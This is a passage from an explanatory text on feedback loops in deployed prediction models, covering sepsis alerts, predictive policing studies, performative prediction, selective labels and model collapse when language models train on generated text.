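
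Trials also show that accuracy alone does not determine how much a model helps patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in a Thai hospital of a different sepsis model, which had an AUC of 0.93. The model reduced the median time to antibiotics from 50 minutes to 46, and the share of patients treated within an hour rose from 60% to 68%. That was a worthwhile gain, but the staff were already so fast that even a perfect model could not have saved the typical patient the 42 minutes saved in Cleveland. The Hospitalist (2022) reported that Epic's own model made little difference to the time to antibiotics in a study of just over 200 patients at a Louisiana hospital.

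### How successful treatment lowers measured accuracy

Once staff act on a model's predictions, its accuracy becomes harder to measure, as with the foot ulcers that protective shoes prevented in the first section. Suppose a model sorts 200 patients a year into 100 at high risk of deteriorating and 100 at low risk. Before the hospital installs it, 40 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients deteriorate. Of the 50 who deteriorate, 40 were high-risk, and of the 150 who stay stable, 90 were low-risk. The AUC, calculated with the same formula as for sorting X-rays by hospital, is ½ × (40/50 + 90/150) = 0.70. The hospital then begins treating everyone in the high-risk group, and only 10 of them deteriorate instead of 40. The AUC falls to ½ × (10/20 + 90/180) = 0.50, the same as random guessing, even though 30 people have avoided serious illness. A manager who monitored only the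 AUC might switch the model off, and 30 more patients a year would then deteriorate.

An accurate model can also harm patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. It then stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they have the worst outlook, even though these tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

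Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow tumours and 40 with fast ones survive six months, and the model's AUC is 0.65. Under the new policy, 70 patients with slow tumours still survive, but only 20 with fast ones do. Twenty more people die, and the AUC rises to 0.75 because the policy makes the prediction of early death come true more often. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. They mention a real score for small cell lung cancer that doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, though they do not claim it has caused this harm.

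Readers can therefore learn little from a change in AUC unless they know whom the hospital treated before and whom the model led it to treat. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every combination for a simple case with one treatment and two groups of patients. They assume that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that the new policy changes outcomes.

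| Policy based on the model | Previous policy | If the AUC rises, the model was | If the AUC falls, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat high-risk patients | Treat no one | harmful | beneficial |
| Treat high-risk patients | Treat everyone | beneficial | harmful |
| Treat low-risk patients | Treat no one | beneficial | harmful |
| Treat low-risk patients | Treat everyone | harmful | beneficial |

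The 200 patients in the earlier example belong in the first row of the table and the radiotherapy patients in the last. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, the AUC of harmful models stayed the same or rose, sometimes by more than 0.1. The table does not include the AUC on historical data, so even an excellent external validation cannot show that a policy based on the model will help.

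Good calibration, meaning that predicted risks match actual risks, does not guarantee that a model is useful either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has been useless for treatment decisions. If the model predicts that 40% of a group will deteriorate, and 40% do so both before and after it is introduced, using it has not changed the outcome for that group.

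Sepsis only partly fits the table, because doctors were already treating many patients before the alarm existed. The alarm is meant to bring treatment to high-risk patients sooner, so one that helps them might well lower its own AUC. Sepsis-3 can also produce an error in the other direction, because researchers usually identify suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient can be recorded as a sepsis case as a result, and the alert then counts as a correct prediction.

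### Silent trials and live tests of the second version

A silent trial avoids both distortions. The model runs on current patients, but staff do not see its scores, so it cannot influence treatment or the labels. Unlike a test on old records, the trial also uses the information available at the moment of each prediction.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran such a trial of Epic's second version in nine Massachusetts hospitals, with 198,494 patient encounters. The AUC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use in quality reporting, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. At a threshold that caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, staff would have had to assess about nine patients to find one case, and the median warning time was 3.4 hours.

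About two thirds of these encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted. Very few of them had sepsis, and they were probably easy to tell apart from very ill patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. It was also 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. Excluding predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower it. The second version therefore seems to depend much less than the first on clinicians' suspicions, though it may still depend on them somewhat.

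*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied the second version in 227,091 encounters at four health systems where staff did see its alerts. AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the predictions had to come before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. The new version outperformed the old one at every site. Because staff saw the alerts, orders prompted by the alerts could have inflated the results. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. However, all four systems had already been using alerts from the old version, so the earlier rate was also subject to their influence.

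To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the threshold had to be 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. At these thresholds, staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. The reported accuracy excludes 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan because those patients met the criteria within their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores in that situation.

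Accuracy also depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, reports that the model's second version had an AUC of 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction. The per-patient figure reflects whether patients who develop sepsis tend to have higher peak scores than those who do not. The per-prediction figure is closer to what a nurse looking at an alert needs to know, which is whether this patient is about to develop sepsis.

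Neither a silent trial nor a validation with live alerts can reveal whether patients do better because of the alarm. Each patient's record contains only one outcome, either with the alert or without it. A randomised trial estimates the missing comparison by averaging over two similar groups:

effect = average outcome with alerts shown − average outcome with alerts hidden

Researchers can also use the group with hidden alerts as a silent trial, to measure the model's accuracy without the influence of its own alerts. Wong and colleagues say that the second version's effect on mortality still needs study. The evidence is more encouraging for a different Epic score, which predicts deterioration in general. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that mortality fell by 18% when a New Jersey health system sent that score's alerts automatically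 to teams that treat patients in sudden decline. This result is for the score and the teams together, so a hospital that installed only the score could not count on the same reduction.

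## Predictive policing: decisions that shape the next round of training data

A sepsis alert can change what staff write in a patient's record, which changes the data that developers may later use to build another model. In predictive policing, this feedback can happen every day. Police departments use software to decide where to patrol, officers there discover and record some crimes, and the software makes its next forecast from the updated records.

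### From recorded incidents to patrol areas

Place-based systems forecast where crimes will happen rather than who will commit them. PredPol, one of the best known, comes from a company founded in 2012. Almost sixty US cities were using the software by 2015. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) describes how one large urban force used it. The software divides the city into 500-by-500-foot boxes and estimates the risk of crime in each box for the coming shift. Officers receive a map of the 24 riskiest boxes in their district and patrol them between calls.

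The forecast rate of crime in a box at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tₖ))

where the tₖ are the times of earlier incidents there. The background rate μ is constant. Each incident adds a temporary increase, whose size depends on θ and ω and which fades at a speed set by ω, much as aftershocks die away after an earthquake. Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, with θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1. One burglary triples the forecast to 0.03, and half of the increase is gone after a week.

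The model's only inputs are the type, place and time of recorded incidents. According to the investigative technology news organisation The Markup (2021), PredPol argued that leaving out race removed the risk of the civil rights violations seen with other predictive models. But a model can still reproduce a disparity in its data, as the health-care algorithm that predicted spending did. A crime enters police records only if someone notices it and an officer writes it down. If two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences a month, and police discover 20% of them in one and 2% in the other, the records will contain 20 offences for the first and 2 for the second. A model that forecast those records perfectly would place ten times as many offences in the first neighbourhood as in the second, even though the true numbers are equal.

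### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested this with drug crime, because health surveys measure drug use without relying on police data. They built a synthetic population of Oakland, California, that matched the city's demographics, and used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. They compared these estimates with police records from 2010.

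Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but the police records were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times more drug arrests than areas elsewhere. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the records for every day of 2011 and noted which places it would have flagged. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups had similar estimated rates of drug use.

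That result reflects bias already in the records. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac simulated police discovering 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these crimes to the data for later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted places widened over the year. Because they chose the 20%, the simulation shows that the algorithm does not correct for extra discoveries, but not how large the effect is in a real city.

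Critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that people may take drugs away from home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac answer that most drug use happens indoors, often in private homes, and that about 65% of the incidents in their data were for possession rather than dealing. They also say that their argument applies to any crime that police record unevenly. That is true, but the bias may be much larger or smaller for burglary, which victims usually discover themselves.

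### An urn with two districts

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) explains the feedback with a model simple enough to solve. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers an incident there, the urn gains another ball of the same colour. Incidents in the other district add no balls because no officer is there to discover them.

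Suppose first that a patrol is equally likely to find an incident in either district. The share of patrols going to A eventually settles at a random value. If the urn starts with *a* red balls and *b* black ones, that value is drawn from the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so A may end up with 5% of patrols or 95%. With ten of each, A's share will be between about 39% and 61% in roughly two runs out of three. Early discoveries matter most because each added ball changes the proportions more when the urn holds few balls. If police had previously looked harder in A and the urn starts with 30 red balls and 10 black, A's share of patrols will stay at 75% on average, even though the two districts have the same amount of crime.

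Now suppose that the rates differ, and write λ_A and λ_B for the chance that a patrol finds an incident in each district. When the urn holds a red and b black balls, the probability that the next ball added is red is

aλ_A / (aλ_A + bλ_B)

If λ_B is larger, this is always below A's current share of the urn, so A's share tends to shrink. Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually falls to zero. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, an officer guided by the urn would in the long run spend all his time in B, although a proportional split would give A 47.6% of the patrols.

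This result describes the limit, which can take a very long time to reach. If we ignore chance, B's count grows in proportion to A's count raised to the power 1.1. If each district starts with ten balls, B would not reach 90% of patrols until the urn held about 350 billion balls, which would take billions of years at these rates. Real systems reach lopsided splits sooner because they discard old records. If 1% of the balls disappear each day, the same shift takes about six years. But the urn would then hold only about ten balls at a time, so chance might well give all the patrols to one district before the six years are up, and it could be the district with less crime.

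Ensign and colleagues used the Oakland data to simulate an urn with this rate of forgetting. They compared the district with the most recorded drug incidents (609) to the one with the second most (379). Based on estimated drug use, the first district should have received 56.7% of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share converged to 100%.

### Weighting incidents by the chance of seeing them

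Ensign and colleagues' correction relies on the fact that the police know how often they patrolled each district. If p is the probability of patrolling A on a given day, the expected number of incidents recorded there is pλ_A. Counting each of them as 1/p incidents gives

p × λ_A × (1/p) = λ_A

which no longer depends on p. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and use it when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample. Suppose police patrol A on 900 days out of 1,000 and B on the other 100, and find incidents on 10% of days in each. The records will show 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. Weighted, they become 90/0.9 = 100 and 10/0.1 = 100.

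Ensign and colleagues used a version that discards records at random instead of weighting them. It keeps an incident in A with a probability equal to B's chance of a patrol, and an incident in B with a probability equal to A's chance. Their corrected urns converged on the right split. They also applied the correction to the data going into PredPol's algorithm, but not to the algorithm itself. Its allocations had varied wildly between simulated years, but after the correction they fluctuated noisily around the correct value.

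The correction requires every district to have some chance of a patrol. These simulations chose each day's district by lottery, but PredPol selected the boxes with the highest forecasts. If a box is never on the map and officers do not otherwise visit it, there are no discoveries there to weight. A police force would therefore have to send some patrols to randomly chosen places, even where the forecast risk is low. The correction also assumes that officers notice and record the same share of crimes wherever they go.

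### Crimes that residents report

Vendors say these studies examine data that their products don't use. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, report that PredPol said it used neither arrests nor drug offences, and that the makers of HunchLab, a competing product, said it relied on victims' reports. Residents can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby.

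The urn model gives this reply considerable support. Ensign and colleagues extended it so that residents' reports add to both districts' counts every day, while discoveries still add only to the count of the district with the patrol. The table shows the results of their formula for two pairs of crime rates, under their assumption that reports reflect the true rates.

| Weight on residents' reports | A's share of patrols, rates of 10% (A) and 11% (B) | A's share of patrols, rates of 10% (A) and 20% (B) |
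|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 46.4% | 26.8% |
| 90% | 47.5% | 32.5% |
| 100% (the correct share) | 47.6% | 33.3% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that reports reduce the runaway effect without removing it. But when reports have a weight of 90%, the remaining error is less than one percentage point, and discoveries by patrols make up about 6% of the records. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives a similar real figure across all crimes, with victims and witnesses reporting about 80% of recorded crimes and police at the scene about 6%. Runaway feedback from discoveries is therefore probably a minor problem for burglary or car theft, but it could be serious for drug possession, where few people call the police.

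The weak assumption is that crime reports reflect true crime rates. Akpinar and colleagues tested what happens when they do not, using a survey of about 10,000 residents of Bogotá, Colombia. The share of people who had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014 ranged from 5% to 18% across the city's 19 districts, and the share of victims who told the police ranged from 13% to 33%. They simulated six years of crime to match these figures, trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes alone, and used it each day to pick the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime.

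Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate and the lowest reporting rate, and the model picked only 20% of the correct number of squares there. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported crimes, it picked 126%. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be selected. Patrols did not affect the data in this simulation, so unequal reporting was enough to send police to the wrong places even without a feedback loop.

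An obvious remedy, dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate, brought the number of selected squares close to the correct number in most districts, but the squares selected were often the wrong ones. If only 13% of crimes are reported, a square's count depends heavily on which victims happened to call the police, and multiplying every count in the district by the same factor does not restore the missing information. Estimating a reporting rate for each square would require hundreds of local surveys. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for areas whose reporting patterns differ from those of similar areas, so that someone can investigate, but does not try to estimate the missing crimes.

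It is also hard to guess which neighbourhoods such errors would harm. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44% of assaults in which the victim and attacker were both Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations. Where that pattern holds, models trained on victims' reports would send too many patrols to Black neighbourhoods.

### Stable models and best models

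The urn is a special case of a more general problem. The expected error in the first section was an average over a fixed distribution of cases. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, let the distribution depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it, the average loss in use is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

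They call this the performative risk. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases on which someone will judge them.

Perdomo and colleagues call the best model, the one with the lowest performative risk, performatively optimal. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The two are usually different. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. We can restate their example with invented numbers for two districts, A and B. Without forecasts, police would record an incident on 70% of days in A and 30% of days in B. Forecasts change these rates because officers look harder where they expect crime. Each percentage point by which the forecast for A exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to A's recorded rate and subtracts the same amount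 from B's.

| Model | Forecast for A and B | Recorded rates when police use it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on records from before its use | 70%, 30% | 74%, 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75%, 25% | 75%, 25% | 0.188 |
| Best | 83%, 17% | 77%, 23% | 0.183 |

Retraining raises the forecast for A from 70% to 74%, then to 74.8%, and so on towards 75%. At that point the model appears to pass every test, because its forecasts match new records exactly and retraining does not change it. Yet the recorded gap between the districts is now 50 points, and the model created 10 of them. A held-out test set from the same period cannot reveal this, because the model influenced those records too. In the extreme case of the urn, once every patrol goes to B, every discovered incident is in B, as the model predicted.

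The model with the lowest error in the table is miscalibrated. Its exaggerated forecasts lower its error by pushing the recorded rates further apart, which makes incidents easier to predict. It is the best model only by the chosen loss, and residents of A might reasonably prefer a model with a higher loss.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove when repeated retraining will settle. Let ε be the most that the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters. Let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply it rises around its lowest point, and β a limit on how quickly its slope can change. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

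ε < γ/β

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the example, each round shrinks the distance to a fifth. A stable model is at most 2Lε/γ away from a best one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data, so the two are close when predictions have little influence on the data.

If predictions strongly influence the outcomes they predict, retraining may never settle. Suppose a forecast of high crime brings a patrol that prevents all crime in a district. No crime is recorded that day, so the next forecast is low, the patrol leaves and crime returns. The forecasts then alternate indefinitely, because either one becomes wrong once the police act on it.

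*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously will reach stability no matter how the data respond to the model. Some cases have no single stable model, so the result must cover looser kinds of stability, such as the stability of a mixture of models. If stability is this easy to reach, it is weak evidence that a model is good.

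### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

A decision can also determine whether anyone learns the outcome. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Ensign and colleagues mention that employers see job performance only for the people they hire, and that we learn whether prisoners would reoffend only if they are released. Bail decisions have the same problem, because a court can record whether a defendant came back for trial only if the judge released them.

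Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge learns in court that 50 of them have relatives willing to house them, which the files do not mention, and releases those 50. Five of them (10%) fail to return. Of the 50 the judge detained, 20 (40%) would have failed to return. A model trained on the files of released defendants will predict a 10% risk for everyone with such a file, and this prediction will look accurate on a held-out test set of other released defendants. If the court then adopts the model and releases all 100, 25 will fail to return instead of the predicted 10.

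With R = 1 for release and R = 0 for detention, the risk for defendants with file x is

P(Y | x) = P(Y | x, R = 1) P(R = 1 | x) + P(Y | x, R = 0) P(R = 0 | x)

The court's data do not constrain P(Y | x, R = 0), which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall risk in the example could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. Weighting does not help here as it did for the patrols, because the judge used information missing from the files, whereas the lottery that assigned patrols depended only on recorded numbers. A court could learn more if it assigned cases to judges at random and some judges released more people than others, because the lenient judges' records would include defendants whom stricter judges would have detained.

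### Arrests in Los Angeles and a second city

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) tested the concern about race with data from a real trial in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Akpinar and colleagues describe them as affiliated with PredPol. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received a daily map with 20 boxes to patrol. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the other days. The officers did not know which method had been used. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

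Across the divisions as a whole, neither the number of arrests nor their split between Black, Latino and white people differed significantly between analyst days and algorithm days. Arrests inside the boxes were about twice as high on algorithm days. The table gives the analyst's figure first and the algorithm's second, with North Hollywood's arrests adjusted because it had fewer algorithm days.

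| Division | Arrests in boxes | Black share of those arrests | Arrests per 100 reported crimes in boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33, 61 | 6%, 15% | 14.9, 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34, 57 | 26%, 26% | 7.0, 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102, 208 | 70%, 76% | 10.3, 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the algorithm's accuracy, since its boxes contained more than twice as many reported crimes. They also found no significant difference in the ethnic split of arrests inside the boxes (p = 0.40), but the numbers are small. In Southwest, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 percentage points in the Black share of arrests to a rise of about 17.

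The trial is good evidence against a large, immediate change in whom police arrest, compared with using analysts' maps. It does not test whether arrests were already biased, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, because the comparison days had the same officers and divisions. They also had no adequate data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. The trial could not detect a feedback loop that builds up over time, because the two kinds of day alternated at random within each division and any effect of the algorithm on the records would have carried over into the comparison days. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of crime in the trial, and say that pessimism may be warranted for systems that forecast arrests, or crimes that police can choose whether to pursue.

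Jabri's study covers individual boxes in another city. In November 2019, its police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used to choose boxes. The software kept calculating the old boxes, but officers no longer saw them, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers had received with similar ones that they never received. Police presence reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes. It also increased racial disparities in arrests. For serious violence, the disparity grew because arrests of white people fell. For traffic incidents, there was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people rose.

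These results suggest that feedback can go in either direction. If patrols prevent burglaries in a box, its recorded burglaries fall and so does its forecast, which is the opposite of the runaway effect in the urn. If patrols lead to more traffic stops and the software learns from those, the box's forecast rises. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which used crime data from Baltimore, also warns that the direction of bias in its simulated systems could reverse over longer periods.

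Evidence that predictive policing reduces crime is also mixed. In Los Angeles, at average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the difference was not statistically clear. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no evidence of a reduction, and another in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones. The Pittsburgh trial recorded only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, so patrols can apparently deter crime without adding many arrests to the records.

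### Predictions that nobody acted on

When police patrol a box and no crime is reported there, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have prevented the crime. Measuring accuracy therefore requires boxes that police did not visit. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) found them in Plainfield, New Jersey. Police there had bought the software, by then renamed Geolitica, but said they had never used it to direct patrols, so its use there amounted to a silent trial like those of the sepsis model. Officers visited the predicted box during the forecast period for only 129 of the 23,760 predictions made between February and December 2018, apparently by coincidence.

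The Markup excluded those predictions and checked whether each of the remaining 23,631 matched a crime of the same type later reported in the same place and shift. Fewer than 100 of them (under 0.5%) were correct. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries. The software predicted 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types it forecast.

The success rate is low partly because these crimes are rare, just as most of the foot ulcer model's alarms were false when it moved to general practice. There were only 139 robberies and aggravated assaults in ten months, and the software made 5,722 predictions of them. The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than throwing darts at a map. That seems fair for burglaries but too harsh for robberies and assaults. By a rough calculation, picking at random from the about 360 locations the software ever flagged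 would have been right less than 0.1% of the time for either category.

Random guessing is a poor standard of comparison because officers already know where crime tends to happen. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) quotes the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, who wrote that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience. The Plainfield test also shares a weakness with the software's own data. It used reported crimes as its measure of truth, so it can show how well the software predicted reports but not how well it predicted crime.

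### What police and governments have done since

Geolitica did not publicly respond to these findings and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, hired its engineers and took over its customers, but told The Markup that it had not bought the crime prediction code. Place-based forecasting continues without Geolitica. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026, calls it a natural extension of hot spot policing, for which the evidence is strong, but says that departments need to confirm that particular tools work.

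US agencies also make predictions from data about individuals. Techdirt's *Predictive policing* page relays a September 2026 report by 404 Media that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass leads to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Selective labels may be a bigger problem for such a system than for PredPol, because police learn what a car contains only if they search it.

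The British government is expanding its use of forecasts. In August 2025, it announced a crime map of England and Wales in *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*. Prototypes are due in April 2026, and the map is due to be working by 2030. It is meant to combine data from police, councils and social services, including data on the behaviour of known offenders. Data from outside the police could reveal crimes that victims never reported, but those services also hold more data on the people they deal with most.

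A new national centre called PoliceAI will test tools for police forces and publish a register of those in use, according to the UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). Crime forecasting is not among the centre's priorities for its first year, and chief officers will still decide which tools to use. *Demand Limits on Police AI*, by the civil liberties group Liberty, calls for compulsory independent testing before any system is used, followed by continuous monitoring. Testing a crime map this way would need some data collected independently of the map's predictions, such as victim surveys or records from patrols sent to randomly chosen places.

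## Language models trained on text written by language models

Police forecasting models are trained on records that earlier forecasts helped to create. Developers of large language models face a similar loop. They first train a model on vast amounts of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. People then publish the finished model's text online, and the next crawl of the web collects it. A developer who trains a new model on that crawl assumes that the newly collected text resembles the text that made earlier models work, but people's use of those models could make this assumption false.

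Researchers call the feared result model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy over generations of models trained on earlier models' output. (Web crawls can also bring benchmark answers into the training data, as happened with SWE-bench, but that raises scores.)

### Nine generations of a small model

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment, published in *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next model. That model's output became the training data for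 the one after it, and so on.

The researchers measured each generation's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. A model that gave equal probability to 20 possible tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 20. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 when the researchers kept none of the original data, but they found only minor degradation when they added a random 10% of it to every generation's training set. The article elsewhere gives a perplexity of 34 for the model trained on real text, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Even 28 is far better than the 115 that OPT-125m scored before it was trained on any of the Wikipedia articles.

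The text itself changed more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with some muddled sentences about architecture. The ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to score the later generations' text. The first model assigned high probability to a growing share of it, which suggests that rarer material was disappearing. But some of it was text that the first model would almost never have produced, because each generation had also learned its predecessors' mistakes.

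Some of this narrowing may come from the researchers' use of beam search to generate the text. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so it favours common phrasing even if the model has learned the rare phrasing well. To test whether repetition caused the decline, the researchers penalised repeated phrases, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

### Why variety disappears

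Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error that can build up over generations of models. A model may be too simple to represent the data, the training procedure may fail to find the best fit, and a finite sample may leave out parts of the data. This third source alone is enough to cause collapse.

If a dataset has M sentences and a phrase has probability q of appearing in each, the probability that it appears in none of them is (1 − q)ᴹ. When q is one in 1,000 and M is 1,000, this is about 37%. If the phrase is missing, a model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its data will give it a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it.

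The same thing happens to the spread of a normal distribution. Take n samples from a distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and fit a normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The fitted mean is the sample average x̄, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance from x̄. This can be written as

(1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)²

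The first term on the right is σ² on average. The second is σ²/n on average, because that is the variance of a mean of n samples. The expected fitted variance is therefore σ²(1 − 1/n). Now draw n new samples from the fitted distribution, fit again, and repeat. Each round multiplies the expected variance by the same factor, so after t generations

E[variance] = σ² (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations, on average. The median is only about 13%, because a few runs that happen to keep a large variance pull the average up. The fitted mean also wanders, since each generation inherits the sampling error of all the previous ones.

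The usual correction of dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the downward bias in each step, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still collapses to zero with probability 1 as the generations continue. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage rises and falls reduce it. For example, a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves 99% of the starting value.

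Larger samples slow the loss of variance. With a million samples instead of 100, a hundred generations would remove only about 0.01% of the expected variance. For the model with discrete phrases, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that the expected number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. They calculate that if this applied to the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But the calculation assumes that every model fits its data perfectly, and rare phrases vanish long before only one phrase remains. The small model in the *Nature* experiment got worse within nine generations.

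### Replacing data and adding to it

The normal distribution loses its spread because everyone throws away the real samples after the first fit. The theory in the *Nature* article makes the same assumption. It describes each generation's data as a mixture

pᵢ₊₁ = α × (newest model's output) + β × (previous generation's data) + γ × (original data)

and then sets β and γ to zero, leaving only the newest model's output. (The article originally printed α and γ as the zeros, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, put right.) Yet the caption to the article's first diagram describes generated data being added to the existing data, and says that this is what happens on the internet. The theory and the more damaging of the two language experiments therefore studied a different process from the one in the diagram.

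In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new dataset of the same size. In one series, the next model trained only on this new dataset. In the other, it trained on the new dataset and all the earlier ones, including the original stories. Replacing the data made the models' predictions worse with each generation. When the data accumulated, the predictions stayed as good or improved for every model size and design tested.

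Models in the second series also had more data, which might have explained the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore ran a third series, in which each new, purely synthetic dataset replaced the last, but the datasets grew at the same rate as in the second series. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the old data helped apart from the increase in size. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, the "real" data in these experiments. The experiments therefore show whether models drift from their starting data, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it.

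To explain the results, Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship between d inputs and a noisy output, then generates new outputs for the next model. Let T be the number of data points per generation and σ² the variance of the noise. The test error after n generations is

replace: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulate: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

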